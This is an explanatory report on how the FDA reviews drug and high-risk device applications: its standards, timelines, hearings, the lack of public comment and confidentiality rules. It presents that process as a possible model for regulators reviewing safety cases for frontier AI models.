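# Confidential FDA approval of drugs and devices as a model for reviewing frontier AI safety cases

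## What does the FDA decide before a drug or device can be sold?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines and high-risk medical devices. The company that applies, known as the sponsor, sends the agency evidence about its product. FDA staff review the evidence largely in private and without a public comment period. Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) use this review as a model for deciding whether developers may release their most capable systems.

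Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an FDA-approved application is in effect. The FDA must refuse an application if the sponsor's tests show that the drug is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe, if the sponsor left out tests it could reasonably have run, or if there is too little information to decide. The FDA therefore does not have to prove that a drug does harm in order to keep it off the market.

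### The legal standards

A drug's maker must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. Congress defined this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including trials in people, that would let qualified experts fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug will have the effect its label claims. For decades the FDA generally took the plural "investigations" to mean two trials, though the statute also lets it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

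The Code of Federal Regulations' *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* sets out what makes a study well controlled. The purpose is to separate the drug's effect from the natural course of the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. A study therefore needs a comparison group, whose members may receive a placebo, a different dose, an established treatment or no treatment. In some cases, the records of earlier patients can serve as the comparison. If a new drug and an established treatment perform alike, either both worked or neither did, so the sponsor has to explain why the FDA should conclude that both worked.

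The standard for safety is less precise. The sponsor must have tested the drug by "all methods reasonably applicable", and the results must show that it is safe under the conditions of use on the proposed label. No fixed number of patients or rate of side effects determines whether a drug is safe, and the FDA uses its scientific judgement to decide how much data a particular drug needs. Hardly any drug is harmless, so in practice the agency weighs risk against benefit, and the sponsor must argue in its application that the benefits outweigh the risks for the use on the label. Approval is for a stated use, so the same drug can be approved for one disease and rejected for another.

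High-risk devices, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves, have a separate standard. They belong to class III, the highest of three risk classes. Under the U.S. Code, a device is in class III when lighter controls cannot give enough assurance of safety and effectiveness and it supports or sustains life, is of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The sponsor of such a device needs premarket approval (PMA). The FDA must deny the application unless the sponsor gives "reasonable assurance" that the device is both safe and effective when people use it as the label directs.

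This wording sets a lower standard than the one for drugs, which is tied to controlled investigations. The device provisions of the U.S. Code also direct the FDA to request only the minimum information needed to support a finding of reasonable assurance, though the sponsor still bears the burden of proof.

Most devices take a lighter route, the 510(k). The maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without clinical data on safety and effectiveness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*. The consultancy Emergo by UL counted 3,238 authorisations by this route in 2025, compared with 41 original PMAs. The 510(k) is not the subject here.

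### A drug application, step by step

A drug's sponsor begins with laboratory and animal studies. Before it gives the drug to people, it must send the FDA the design of the proposed trial, the results of the earlier studies and details of the drug's chemistry and manufacture. The trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives this material, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". Trials usually start small, to test dose and tolerability, and end with the large controlled studies that form the basis of the application for approval.

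Before those large studies begin, the sponsor and the FDA can agree on their design, and therefore on what would count as proof. If the sponsor makes a reasonable written request, the FDA must meet with the sponsor to try to agree on the design and size of the trials, and must put any agreement in writing. After testing begins, the agreement can change only if the sponsor consents or the director of the reviewing division identifies a substantial scientific issue that is essential to judging safety or effectiveness.

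The results go into a new drug application (NDA). Biological products such as vaccines and antibodies go through a similar licence application, the BLA. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Content and format of an NDA* contains a long list of what the sponsor must supply:

- Reports of every investigation of the drug that it has sponsored, including uncontrolled studies and studies that it stopped early.
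- Any other pertinent information that it has received from any source, such as foreign sales experience or unpublished papers.
- Technical sections on chemistry and manufacturing, animal toxicology, the drug's passage through the human body, clinical data and statistics.
- Tabulations of data on individual patients.
- On request, samples of the drug, enough for FDA laboratories to run each quality test three times.

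The first two items matter most for a regulator that runs no trials of its own, because a sponsor could make a weak drug look strong by reporting only its favourable studies. The FDA may therefore refuse an application that omits a study without explanation or contains an untrue statement of a material fact.

The FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. If it is, the agency "files" it and the formal review clock starts. If the agency declines to file the application because it is incomplete, the sponsor can ask for an informal conference and then insist on a review anyway, which the regulations call filing "over protest".

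FDA physicians then assess the clinical trials, statisticians check the analyses, chemists examine how the company makes the drug, and pharmacologists and toxicologists read the animal studies. Inspectors visit factories and trial sites. The FDA reported that 5,153 full-time-equivalent staff supported drug review in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Much of the money comes from companies whose products it reviews, which paid $1.458 billion in user fees that year. For some products, the FDA also consults an advisory committee of outside experts.

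Reviewers and the sponsor exchange questions throughout the review. Reviewers must promptly tell the sponsor about deficiencies it can easily correct, which they may do by telephone, by letter or in a meeting. About 90 days after submission, the sponsor of a wholly new drug can meet the reviewers to hear how the review is going. About a month later, the sponsor must send an update with any new safety information. Reviewers ordinarily hold major scientific objections until the end, because these require considering the whole application.

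The review ends in one of two letters. An approval letter allows the sponsor to start selling. A complete response letter (CRL) tells the sponsor that the FDA will not approve the application in its present form, describes the specific deficiencies and, where possible, recommends how to address them. The sponsor can then fix and resubmit the application, which starts a new review cycle of two or six months depending on how much has changed. It can also withdraw the application or ask for a hearing on whether the FDA has grounds to refuse approval. A CRL is not the final refusal under the statute. That requires a formal order, which the FDA can issue only after offering a hearing and which the sponsor may challenge in a federal appeals court.

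The FDA approves many drugs in the first round of review. Its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* gives preliminary first-cycle approval rates for fiscal 2024 applications of 76 percent for priority review, which is for drugs that promise a significant improvement in treatment, and 68 percent for standard review. The report describes these as percentages of applications filed in one place and of applications eventually approved in another. If the second description is right, an application's chance of approval in the first round is lower than these rates.

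### A device application

The PMA route is similar. According to the FDA's *PMA Review Process*, the agency decides within 45 days whether the application is complete enough to file, and specialists then examine the engineering, laboratory and clinical evidence. The FDA audits the clinical study data and may inspect the factory. It sends the sponsor letters listing deficiencies, and the sponsor can request a meeting within 100 days of filing to discuss the state of the review. An outside panel generally also reviews the first device of its kind.

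The FDA has more possible responses to a device application than to a drug application. Besides approving or denying a device application, it can send an "approvable" letter listing the remaining information or conditions it needs, or a "not approvable" letter explaining why the application fails as it stands. Under the device rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a sponsor's silence or omission can count as a false statement of material fact if it would lead a reasonable person to a particular conclusion about safety or effectiveness, even if the sponsor did not mean to mislead.

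After approval, the maker must still report adverse events, and it generally needs a supplementary approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Emergo by UL counted 2,210 authorisations of supplements to device premarket approvals (PMAs) in 2025, more than fifty for every original PMA. The FDA can withdraw a drug's or device's approval if later evidence undermines it.

### How long it takes

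The statute gives the FDA 180 days for both drugs and devices, or longer if the sponsor agrees. In practice, the deadlines that matter are the performance goals the agency commits to in return for user fees. It aims to meet each of the goals below in 90 percent of cases.

| Application | Limit in the statute | FDA's goal | Recent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, priority review | 180 days from filing | 6 months from filing | Median of 8.0 months to approval, fiscal 2025 |
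| New drug, standard review | 180 days from filing | 10 months from filing | Median of 12.0 months to approval, fiscal 2025 |
| High-risk device, no outside panel | 180 days from filing | 180 days of FDA time | Average of 171 days of FDA time and 320 days in all, applications received in fiscal 2024 |

The median drug review times almost exactly match the goals once the 60-day filing period is added, so the FDA tends to use the time it has. It met the goal for 38 of 40 priority applications and 27 of 29 standard ones from fiscal 2024. The agency has shown signs of strain since then. An analysis by the investment bank RBC Capital Markets, covered in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025), found that the FDA missed 11 percent of its decision dates in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4 percent before.

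For devices, the gap between 171 and 320 days is time the application spent with the company, because the FDA's clock stops while the company answers questions. The figures come from the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) and cover major supplements as well as original PMAs. Eight of the 63 decisions in that group were "not approvable" letters.

MedTech Dive (2026) reported longer times from an analysis by the brokerage BTIG, in which original PMAs approved in the first half of 2026 had taken almost 599 days on average, up from about 402 the year before. A few very slow cases raised that average. BTIG also grouped devices by the date the FDA approved them, while the FDA's own figures group them by the date it received them.

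### How Congress built the system

Congress put these requirements in place over four decades, mostly in response to disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred Americans. Its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent, and no law required it to test the mixture for toxicity. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. An application took effect without FDA approval unless the agency objected within a set period.

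Congress amended the drug law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Sponsors now had to provide substantial evidence that a drug was effective, as well as show that it was safe, and could not sell it until the FDA approved it.

Congress created premarket approval (PMA) for devices in 1976, after it had done so for drugs and after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had injured many of its users. A class III device of a type already on sale by the date of that law, 28 May 1976, needs a PMA only if the FDA specifically calls for one. Congress introduced user fees for drugs in 1992 and for devices a decade later.

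### Frontier AI models and safety cases

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power and rail used safety cases long before anyone suggested them for AI. Under some proposals, a regulator would use a developer's safety case to decide whether the developer may release a frontier model, much as the FDA uses a new drug application or a premarket approval application to decide whether a company may sell a drug or device. The two are comparable because in both, a company must persuade a reviewer with evidence that the company itself produced and holds. A drug sponsor runs the trials and keeps the data, and an AI developer runs many of the tests on its own model and controls who else may examine it.

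## Why is there no public comment period on an approval?

The FDA takes public comments before it adopts most regulations, but it does not have to take them before it approves a drug or device. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that sets the basic procedures for federal agencies, divides agency decisions into rules and orders. It requires notice and comment only for rules, and an FDA approval is an order.

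### An approval is an order

In notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and responds to the important ones when it issues the final rule. This suits a decision that will bind many people the agency has never heard from. Adjudication, the process that produces an order, usually decides a particular party's case on facts about that party. A drug application looks like such a case, because one company asks to sell one product and supplies evidence about it.

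The Administrative Procedure Act classes an approval as an order, not a rule. In the text on the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* page, an order is the final outcome of any matter "other than rule making but including licensing", and a licence includes an approval. Without the reference to licensing, an approval could seem to be a rule. The Act defines a rule as an agency statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect" that carries out or prescribes law or policy, and an approval has a particular application and a future effect. The definition of an order in U.S. Congress' *Administrative Procedure Act* (1946), the law as first passed, already included licensing. The FDA's own regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, also define an order to include action on a new drug application.

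The Administrative Procedure Act requires a trial-like procedure, with witnesses and a formal record, only when another statute requires an order to be decided on the record after a hearing. The Act requires very little for other orders, so the procedure for an approval depends almost entirely on the drug and device laws.

### The applicant's hearing

For drugs, Congress protected the applicant by requiring the FDA to offer a hearing before it refuses an application. Under the U.S. Code, the applicant has 30 days to accept. The hearing must then begin within another 90 days unless both sides agree otherwise, and the FDA must issue its order within 90 days of the date it sets for final briefs. The FDA must also give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it withdraws an approval. Only the applicant can use the drug law's special route for appealing refusals and withdrawals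 to a federal appeals court.

Congress gave no comparable rights to people who oppose an approval. The FDA does not have to notify them or offer them a hearing before it approves a drug. One explanation is that a refusal denies an identifiable company something it has asked for, while the people a bad approval would harm are not yet known, and Congress relied on the FDA to protect them. But when the FDA and the sponsor agree on approval, nobody has a right to argue against it before the decision.

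The applicant's right to a hearing also has limits. According to the eCFR's *Formal Evidentiary Public Hearing*, the FDA grants a hearing only on a genuine and substantial issue of fact, never on questions of policy or law. The applicant must identify reliable evidence that would settle the issue in its favour, and the issue must be able to change the outcome. Otherwise the FDA can refuse the application without a hearing, much as a court can give summary judgment without a trial.

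In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a statutory "opportunity for hearing" did not require the FDA to hold one if a company's own submission showed conclusively that it could not succeed. Congress had told the FDA in 1962 to remove ineffective drugs from the market, including drugs it had earlier cleared on safety alone, and the drugs' makers had filed a large number of hearing requests. But a majority of the justices thought the company in that case had submitted enough to earn a hearing.

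*Hynson* concerned withdrawals, but Judge Garcia (2025), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, extended its reasoning to new applications in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*. Vanda had applied in 2018 to sell tasimelteon, a drug the FDA had already approved for a rare sleep disorder, as a treatment for jet lag. The FDA sent a complete response letter in 2019, and Vanda disputed it inside the agency for three years before asking for the opportunity for a hearing. The FDA explained in its formal notice that a jet lag drug must improve both sleep symptoms and next-day functioning, and that Vanda's trials had shown neither. Vanda replied with five expert declarations. In February 2024 the FDA found no genuine dispute of fact and refused both the application and the hearing.

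The court agreed that the FDA may refuse a hearing in principle, but it set aside this refusal. Judges defer most to the FDA when it applies a precise regulatory requirement. "Substantial evidence" is a general standard, so the FDA had to show that Vanda's evidence was conclusively deficient. The court found that the agency had not described that evidence accurately.

Fierce Pharma's *Vanda's shares drop after 2nd FDA rejection for Hetlioz* reported that the FDA reviewed the application again after Vanda's court victory and rejected it a second time in early 2026. By Vanda's account, the agency acknowledged positive results but thought the trials were not similar enough to real jet travel. BriefGlance's *FDA Grants Rare Hearing for Vanda’s Jet Lag Drug After Court Reversal* reported that the FDA granted a formal hearing in March 2026, the first in more than 40 years.

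Hearings seem to be very rare. Vanda's chief executive complained in Pharmaceutical Executive that the FDA had denied every hearing request on a new drug's approvability for at least a decade. He was not a neutral observer, but *The Demise of FDA's Administrative Summary Judgment Standard* (2025), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, also describes the denials as routine and says the Vanda ruling could bring many challenges to them.

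A formal hearing also lets outsiders see the dispute. The FDA must publish a notice of the hearing, list the parts of the record that bear on the issues and put them on public display. For a new drug, though, a hearing normally happens only if the FDA proposes to refuse approval and the applicant contests the refusal.

### Why courts do not add a comment period

*Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978) would be an obstacle for an outsider who sued the FDA for failing to take comments on an approval. In that case, the Atomic Energy Commission had adopted a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel and its waste after a hearing without cross-examination. An appeals court overturned the rule because it considered those procedures inadequate, and the Supreme Court reversed. The Court held that agencies may offer more procedure than Congress requires,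 but that courts generally may not force them to unless the Constitution or extremely compelling circumstances demand it.

The Court worried that if judges could decide afterwards which procedures would have been best, agencies could not know in advance what was enough and would protect themselves by holding something close to a full trial every time. *Vermont Yankee* concerned a rule, but in 1990 the Court applied the same principle to an individual case that the federal agency that insures pensions had decided without a formal hearing.

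Drug approvals affect far more people than most licences do, which is a reasonable argument for letting the public comment on them. Since *Vermont Yankee*, supporters of public comment have had to make that argument to Congress or the FDA rather than to the courts.

### What the public can comment on

The FDA does take comments on many of the general standards it applies to products:

- Regulations go through notice and comment. For some of them, such as certain food standards, the U.S. Code (2010) also requires the FDA to let all interested persons give their views orally or in writing, and opponents then have 30 days to object and request a formal hearing.
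- Guidance documents explain how the FDA interprets the law and what evidence it expects. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts them from notice and comment, but the FDA usually publishes important ones as drafts and takes comments before it finishes them. People may also comment on finished guidance at any time.
- When the FDA wants to require premarket approval for a type of device that was on sale before May 1976, it must publish a proposed order, hold a meeting of an expert panel and consider comments. Similar steps applied when Congress told it to reconsider which older devices belonged in class III.

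The device procedure shows how much the public's chance to comment depends on the wording of the statute. Until 2012 the FDA had to issue a regulation to require premarket approval for an older device type. Congress then replaced the regulation with an order, which would have needed no comment period under the Administrative Procedure Act, but required the agency to consider comments from "all affected stakeholders, including patients, payors, and providers". A separate provision lets people adversely affected by certain device regulations and orders challenge them in a federal appeals court.

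The FDA first issued its definition of a well-controlled drug study in 1969 without asking for comments, and a federal court in Delaware struck it down for that reason. The agency then published the definition as a proposal for public comment and issued a final version in May 1970. Outsiders can therefore comment on what makes a study well controlled, but they have no comparable chance to comment on whether a particular company's study meets the definition.

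The FDA also develops criteria while it decides cases. In its dealings with Vanda, for example, the agency set out a requirement that a jet lag drug improve functioning the next day, and that requirement was decisive. Supreme Court decisions going back to the 1940s generally let agencies choose whether to develop policy through rules or through individual cases. The more general the standard in the statute, the more the FDA decides in individual cases, where the public cannot comment.

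### Citizen petitions

The main formal route for outsiders is the citizen petition, which anyone can file to ask the FDA to take or refrain from an action. A petitioner could ask the agency not to approve a drug, to change its label or to withdraw an approval. The petition must state exactly what the FDA should do and give the factual and legal grounds. The petitioner must also certify that the petition includes all the information and views on which it relies. The FDA puts the petition in a public docket, where others can comment on it.

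Outsiders can file a citizen petition with the FDA, but petitions are a poor substitute for a comment period before an approval. The FDA keeps most of a pending application confidential, so petitioners usually have to argue against evidence they have not read. Companies have also used petitions to delay competitors. A 2007 law bars the FDA from delaying approval of a generic drug because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health.

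Petitions also take a long time. The FDA's rules give it 180 days to respond, but it can meet that deadline with a tentative reply. *Escaping Petition Purgatory* (Schmitt and Malecha, 2025) found that the agency often gives a substantive answer late or not at all. In its most extreme example, the FDA took 14 years to give a substantive reply to a 2002 petition against the abortion drug mifepristone.

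The FDA also took a long time to decide a request about devices, denying it after nearly six years, according to FDAnews' *FDA Denies Request to Expand PMA Revocation Authority* (2011). The consumer group Public Citizen had asked for a regulation that would let the agency withdraw approval from a device that had harmed patients when an equally effective, less risky one was on the market.

### Petitions against a device approval

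Outsiders have a stronger right to challenge the approval of a high-risk device. Under section 515 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, "any interested person" may seek review of an order approving a premarket approval application, and section 515(g) offers two forms of review.

The petitioner can ask for a trial-like hearing, which the FDA must hold unless it finds that the petition lacks good cause. A member of the expert panel that considered the device must testify if the petitioner asks. Alternatively, the petitioner can ask the FDA to refer the approval to a committee of outside experts. The members cannot be full-time federal employees who help administer the Act, and the committee cannot be one of the FDA's regular device panels. The committee studies the data and makes a recommendation. The FDA must publish the committee's report and then affirm or reverse the approval, giving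 its reasons.

The most common way to challenge a decision by the FDA's device centre is to ask the responsible official's supervisor to review it. A challenge can also go to a committee, the Medical Devices Dispute Resolution Panel. In *Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) Appeals Processes* (2022), the FDA describes this route as lengthy, expensive for both sides and potentially adversarial, and says people have "rarely" used it, without giving a count.

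Timing is one likely reason that outsiders rarely seek review. When the FDA approves a device, the eCFR's *Procedures for review of a PMA* requires it to announce the decision, tell the public about the right to seek review and post a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness evidence online. Congress gave companies 30 days to petition after the FDA refuses their device, and set no separate limit for outsiders. But outsiders usually challenge approvals through petitions for reconsideration, which are also due within 30 days of the decision unless there is good cause for delay.

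A petition for reconsideration cannot introduce new information or views. It has to show that the FDA did not adequately consider something already in its record. An outside scientist has about a month to read the summary and find a mistake in a file that is still partly confidential. Filing a petition does not suspend the approval, so the company can keep selling the device in the meantime.

The drug law gives outsiders no right to a hearing on a drug's approval. They can file a citizen petition asking the FDA to begin withdrawing the approval, or ask the agency to reconsider it.

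### Lawsuits

An outsider can also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency action that is arbitrary or unlawful. The FDA's regulation in the eCFR, *Court review of final administrative action; exhaustion of administrative remedies*, generally requires people to petition the agency before they sue, so a slow answer to the petition can also delay the lawsuit.

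The plaintiff then needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the FDA's decision caused and that a court could remedy. Patients injured by a drug or companies that compete with its maker may be able to show one, but people who simply believe the FDA was wrong cannot. The Supreme Court relied on this requirement in 2024 when it rejected a challenge to the FDA's decisions on mifepristone from doctors and medical associations who did not prescribe or use the drug. Even when a plaintiff has standing, judges defer heavily to the FDA's reading of scientific evidence.

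The FDA approved mifepristone in 2000, and a federal judge in Texas suspended the approval in 2023, in a suit that ultimately failed. Schmitt and Malecha write that courts had generally not reviewed the scientific basis of a drug approval before that year. They argue that the FDA's failure to deal effectively with the petitions gave the plaintiffs an opening, and that similar suits are likely. They want a better petition process partly to protect the FDA's scientific judgement from judges without scientific training. Their prediction is uncertain because the Supreme Court's ruling makes such suits harder to bring, but an agency that has answered its critics in detail still has a better record to defend in court.

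### Other licensing laws

Some laws let the public take part in decisions about individual products or sites. The FDA approves new food additives one at a time, as it does drugs, but Congress requires it to do so by regulation. Under the FDA's hearing rules, the agency publishes a notice soon after a company files a petition, and opponents have 30 days after the final regulation to object and ask for a hearing. Under the Atomic Energy Act, people whose interests a reactor licence may affect can request a hearing on it. Environmental Protection Agency regulations give the public at least 30 days to comment on a draft permit for discharging pollution into water.

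Under any other US federal licensing law, the public can likewise comment on an individual approval only if Congress requires it or the agency chooses to allow it. A law requiring approval for frontier AI models would create a licence, so unless it also required public comment, the regulator could approve a developer's safety case without asking the public.

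## What does the FDA keep confidential, and for how long?

The FDA keeps an application secret while reviewing it, and normally does not confirm that it exists. After approval, the agency publishes its own reviews of a drug, or a summary of the evidence on a device, but it withholds most of the underlying data, often for years. Manufacturing methods and formulas can stay secret indefinitely.

This secrecy and the lack of a comment period come from different laws. The Administrative Procedure Act lets the FDA approve a product without asking the public, but it does not require the agency to withhold the file. A regulator could publish an application and take no comments on it, or take comments on a version with the sensitive parts removed. The FDA is already more open about new food additives, whose safety data the public can generally read once the agency announces the company's petition.

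### The laws behind the secrecy

In draft guidance on access to records, the FDA listed the laws that govern what it may disclose: the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the Trade Secrets Act, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and its own regulations.

FOIA gives anyone the right to request records from a federal agency, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone else. An exemption allows an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to.

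That obligation comes mainly from the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law that covers all federal employees. An official who reveals a company's confidential information without legal authority can lose their job and face a fine or up to a year in prison. Courts have read the Act to cover at least everything in Exemption 4. FDA staff therefore cannot release such information just because they think the public would benefit.

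The Trade Secrets Act allows disclosures that the law authorises. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation can authorise disclosure only if it rests on a power Congress gave the agency. This limits how far the FDA can open its files by changing its own rules. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency planned to propose a rule ending its presumption that the mere existence of an application is confidential commercial information. The agency still intended to remove trade secrets and other confidential material from anything it released.

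The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has its own, narrower ban. Section 301(j) makes it a crime to reveal, or use for one's own advantage, a trade secret about a method or process learned through the FDA's regulatory work. For devices, the Act also forbids the FDA to disclose anything that falls under Exemption 4. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), the FDA can share many records it withholds from the public with other federal agencies that agree in writing not to pass them on, but it can share information covered by the statutory bans only as those statutes allow.

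The FDA's regulations apply these laws to particular files. Section 20.61 of title 21 defines the protected categories, section 314.430 covers drugs, section 601.51 covers biological products, and section 814.9 covers devices. The eCFR's *Policy on disclosure of Food and Drug Administration records* commits the agency to the "fullest possible disclosure" consistent with protecting personal privacy, companies' property rights and frank internal discussion.

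### What counts as confidential

A trade secret has a narrow meaning at the FDA. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), which concerned a consumer group's request for records of clinical studies on lenses implanted in the eye, the federal appeals court in Washington defined a trade secret as a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make a product and results from innovation or substantial effort. The court also required a direct link to production. A recipe or sterilisation process can meet this definition, but clinical trial results cannot because manufacturers don't use them to make the product.

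The FDA now has almost the same definition in section 20.61. But clinical results can still be confidential commercial information, which is a much wider category. The eCFR defines it as valuable information that is used in a business and that the information's owner customarily holds in strict confidence.

Until 2019, courts generally also required the government to show that releasing information would make it harder to obtain such information in future, or would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm. *Sometimes the Silence Can Be Like the Thunder* (Lurie and Zieve, 2006) describes how this test worked in a dispute over the diabetes drug Glucophage. Lurie and Zieve were then at Public Citizen, which brought the case.

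The FDA had required the drug's maker, Bristol-Myers Squibb, to study a dangerous side effect after approval, and Public Citizen asked for the study's protocol. The company argued that if the protocol were released, patients would drop out and competitors would spread alarm and learn about its marketing plans. The court consulted two independent experts, who both thought that release was unlikely to harm the company at all, and it ordered the FDA to release the protocol.

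The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for data on how much individual shops received through the food stamp programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is essential. A company in Bristol-Myers Squibb's position would no longer have to show that publication would damage its business.

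The FDA's regulations may limit the effect of this ruling. They tell companies in advance that the agency will release certain records after approval, so a company would find it hard to claim that it had submitted those records under an assurance of privacy. Since 2016, FOIA has also required agencies to foresee harm from disclosure before they withhold a record. That requirement does not apply where another law forbids disclosure, and the Trade Secrets Act may be such a law.

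Companies can also object before the FDA releases their records. A company can mark information as exempt when it submits it, and the designation lasts ten years. If someone requests the records and the FDA thinks it may have to release them, the agency must make reasonable efforts to notify the company, which has ten working days to object. If the FDA still decides to release the records, it waits another five working days so that the company can ask a court to stop it. *Protecting Trade Secrets Disclosed To The FDA* (Nemec, Casey and Melillo, 2018) advises life science companies to be prepared to resist disclosure.

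Nobody has to justify keeping each record confidential in advance. When the FDA rewrote its drug regulations in 1985, a commenter complained that it treated too much safety and effectiveness data as confidential. The commenter wanted each company to index its confidential records and give reasons that the FDA could pass on to anyone who requested the records. In its *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*, the FDA replied that companies would have to index many records whose confidentiality nobody would ever dispute, and that the work would add to its own heavy load of requests. A company usually has to itemise its confidential records only if someone sues to obtain them.

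### A drug and a device, stage by stage

Suppose one company is developing a migraine pill and another an implanted nerve stimulator to treat migraines. The drug company has run three trials, one of which failed. The table shows what the public may learn under the rules at each stage. The drug entries draw mainly on the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), and the device entries on the eCFR's *Confidentiality of data and information in a premarket approval application (PMA) file*.

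| Stage | Migraine pill | Nerve stimulator |
|---|---|---|
| Before filing | The FDA does not confirm that the company has applied to test the pill in people, unless that is already public. The federal trial registry lists most trials after the earliest phase. | The FDA does not confirm that trials are under way, unless that is already public. The registry usually shows trials of a new device only after the FDA allows its sale, unless the company agrees to earlier posting. |
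| Under review | Nothing, including whether an application exists, unless that is already public. If it is, the FDA may release a summary of selected data that bears on a specific pending issue. | The same. |
| Refused | Nothing after a complete response letter (CRL). After a final refusal and any appeals, the safety and effectiveness data, on request. | Nothing after a "not approvable" letter. After a formal denial, a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness information. After any appeals, the rest of that information, unless it is confidential. |
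| Approved | The FDA's reviews and decision documents. Trial protocols, side-effect reports and correspondence, with confidential parts removed. The remaining safety and effectiveness data only once a generic copy could win approval. | A detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness information. Trial protocols, side-effect reports and correspondence, with confidential parts removed. |
| Abandoned | The safety and effectiveness data, on request, if the company had filed for approval. | The safety and effectiveness data, unless they are still confidential. |

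These rules bind the FDA but not the companies, so the drug company can announce its two successful trials during the review and leave out the failed one. Lurie and Zieve note that companies often report their applications to financial regulators and seek press coverage for favourable results. Once an announcement has made the application's existence public, the FDA can acknowledge the application, but it still can't release the data. It can correct a misleading account only with a summary, and only if a specific pending issue calls for public consideration. The regulation's example of such an issue is an open advisory committee session.

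The FDA discloses a few other things before approval. On request, it must release certain information about trials that enrol patients who cannot consent, such as people who arrive at a hospital unconscious. If the migraine pill also treated a rare disease, the company might seek orphan-drug status, which brings financial benefits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in requests and applications* (2011) keeps a pending request for that status secret, but the FDA publishes a list of the drugs that receive it.

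### Refused and abandoned products

The device rules require more disclosure about refusals than the drug rules do. When the FDA denies a PMA, it must announce that the application exists and release a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness information behind its decision. The drug regulation has no equivalent requirement for a CRL. The FDA has published some CRLs since 2025, but *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that it seemed to have stopped.

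The device rule leads to less disclosure in practice than it appears to, because the duty to publish a summary begins only with an order denying approval, and a "not approvable" letter is not such an order. The maker of the nerve stimulator can answer the letter with new evidence or withdraw its application, and so never receive a formal denial. Withdrawal does, however, make the non-confidential safety and effectiveness data available to the public. The drug company can leave a CRL unanswered for much longer without triggering disclosure, provided it says it is still working on the pill.

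The two sets of rules also define abandonment differently. The FDA can treat a PMA as abandoned if the company does not respond to a request for information within 180 days and then fails to contact the agency within seven days of a warning. A drug application is abandoned when "no work is being or will be undertaken" to have it approved. Lurie and Zieve point out that outsiders cannot check a company's stated plans, so a company can keep its data confidential by saying it has not abandoned the application.

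Information about products that fail before the company files for approval is even harder to get. Public Citizen asked for the files on five drugs whose makers had effectively dropped them during human trials for safety reasons. The court held that the law that opens abandoned applications to the public covers only applications for approval, and it ordered the FDA to release just one of the files. An earlier case concerned fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that had killed five patients in a trial. The sponsor, Eli Lilly, said it would continue to develop the drug, and the court let the FDA withhold the records because releasing them could save competitors time and money.

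In the case of the five dropped drugs, the court also refused to weigh the public health benefits of disclosure against the harm to the company. It treated FOIA as a way for people to find out what the government is doing, so it did not count other benefits of release.

### What the FDA publishes after approval

The main public record on an approved drug is the action package. An internal manual from the FDA (2016) describes this as a collection of reviews, communications and other documents that officials use for their final review of an application. In 2007 Congress required the agency to put the packages on its website. Under the U.S. Code, a package must include:

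- The documents that the FDA generated in reviewing the application.
- The company's proposed labelling.
- A summary review with the conclusions of each scientific discipline, any critical disagreements with the company or within the review team, and how the FDA resolved them.
- The decision document from the responsible division and office directors, with a separate review if they disagree with the summary.
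- The names of the officials who took part in the decision, if they consent.

Managers may not alter a scientific review once it is final. If the FDA approves the migraine pill, outsiders can read how its statisticians and physicians judged the failed trial and whether any of them opposed approval.

If a drug's active ingredient is new, the FDA must publish the package within 30 days of approval. For other drugs, it has 30 days from the third FOIA request for the package. It must publish the summary review within 48 hours of approval, unless the review needs redaction.

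Delays can therefore be long for drugs whose ingredients are already on the market. In 2012, Public Citizen's *Letter to FDA Addressing Recent Failures to Disclose* listed five packages that had taken, or the group expected to take, 5 to 13 months to appear. All five were for new combinations or versions of known drugs, which the 30-day deadline after approval does not cover.

For many years the FDA posted a separate review from each discipline. According to Public Citizen, the FDA announced in June 2019 that it had begun using an integrated review process. A single document is easier to read, but it may make it harder to see what each reviewer thought before the team agreed on a text.

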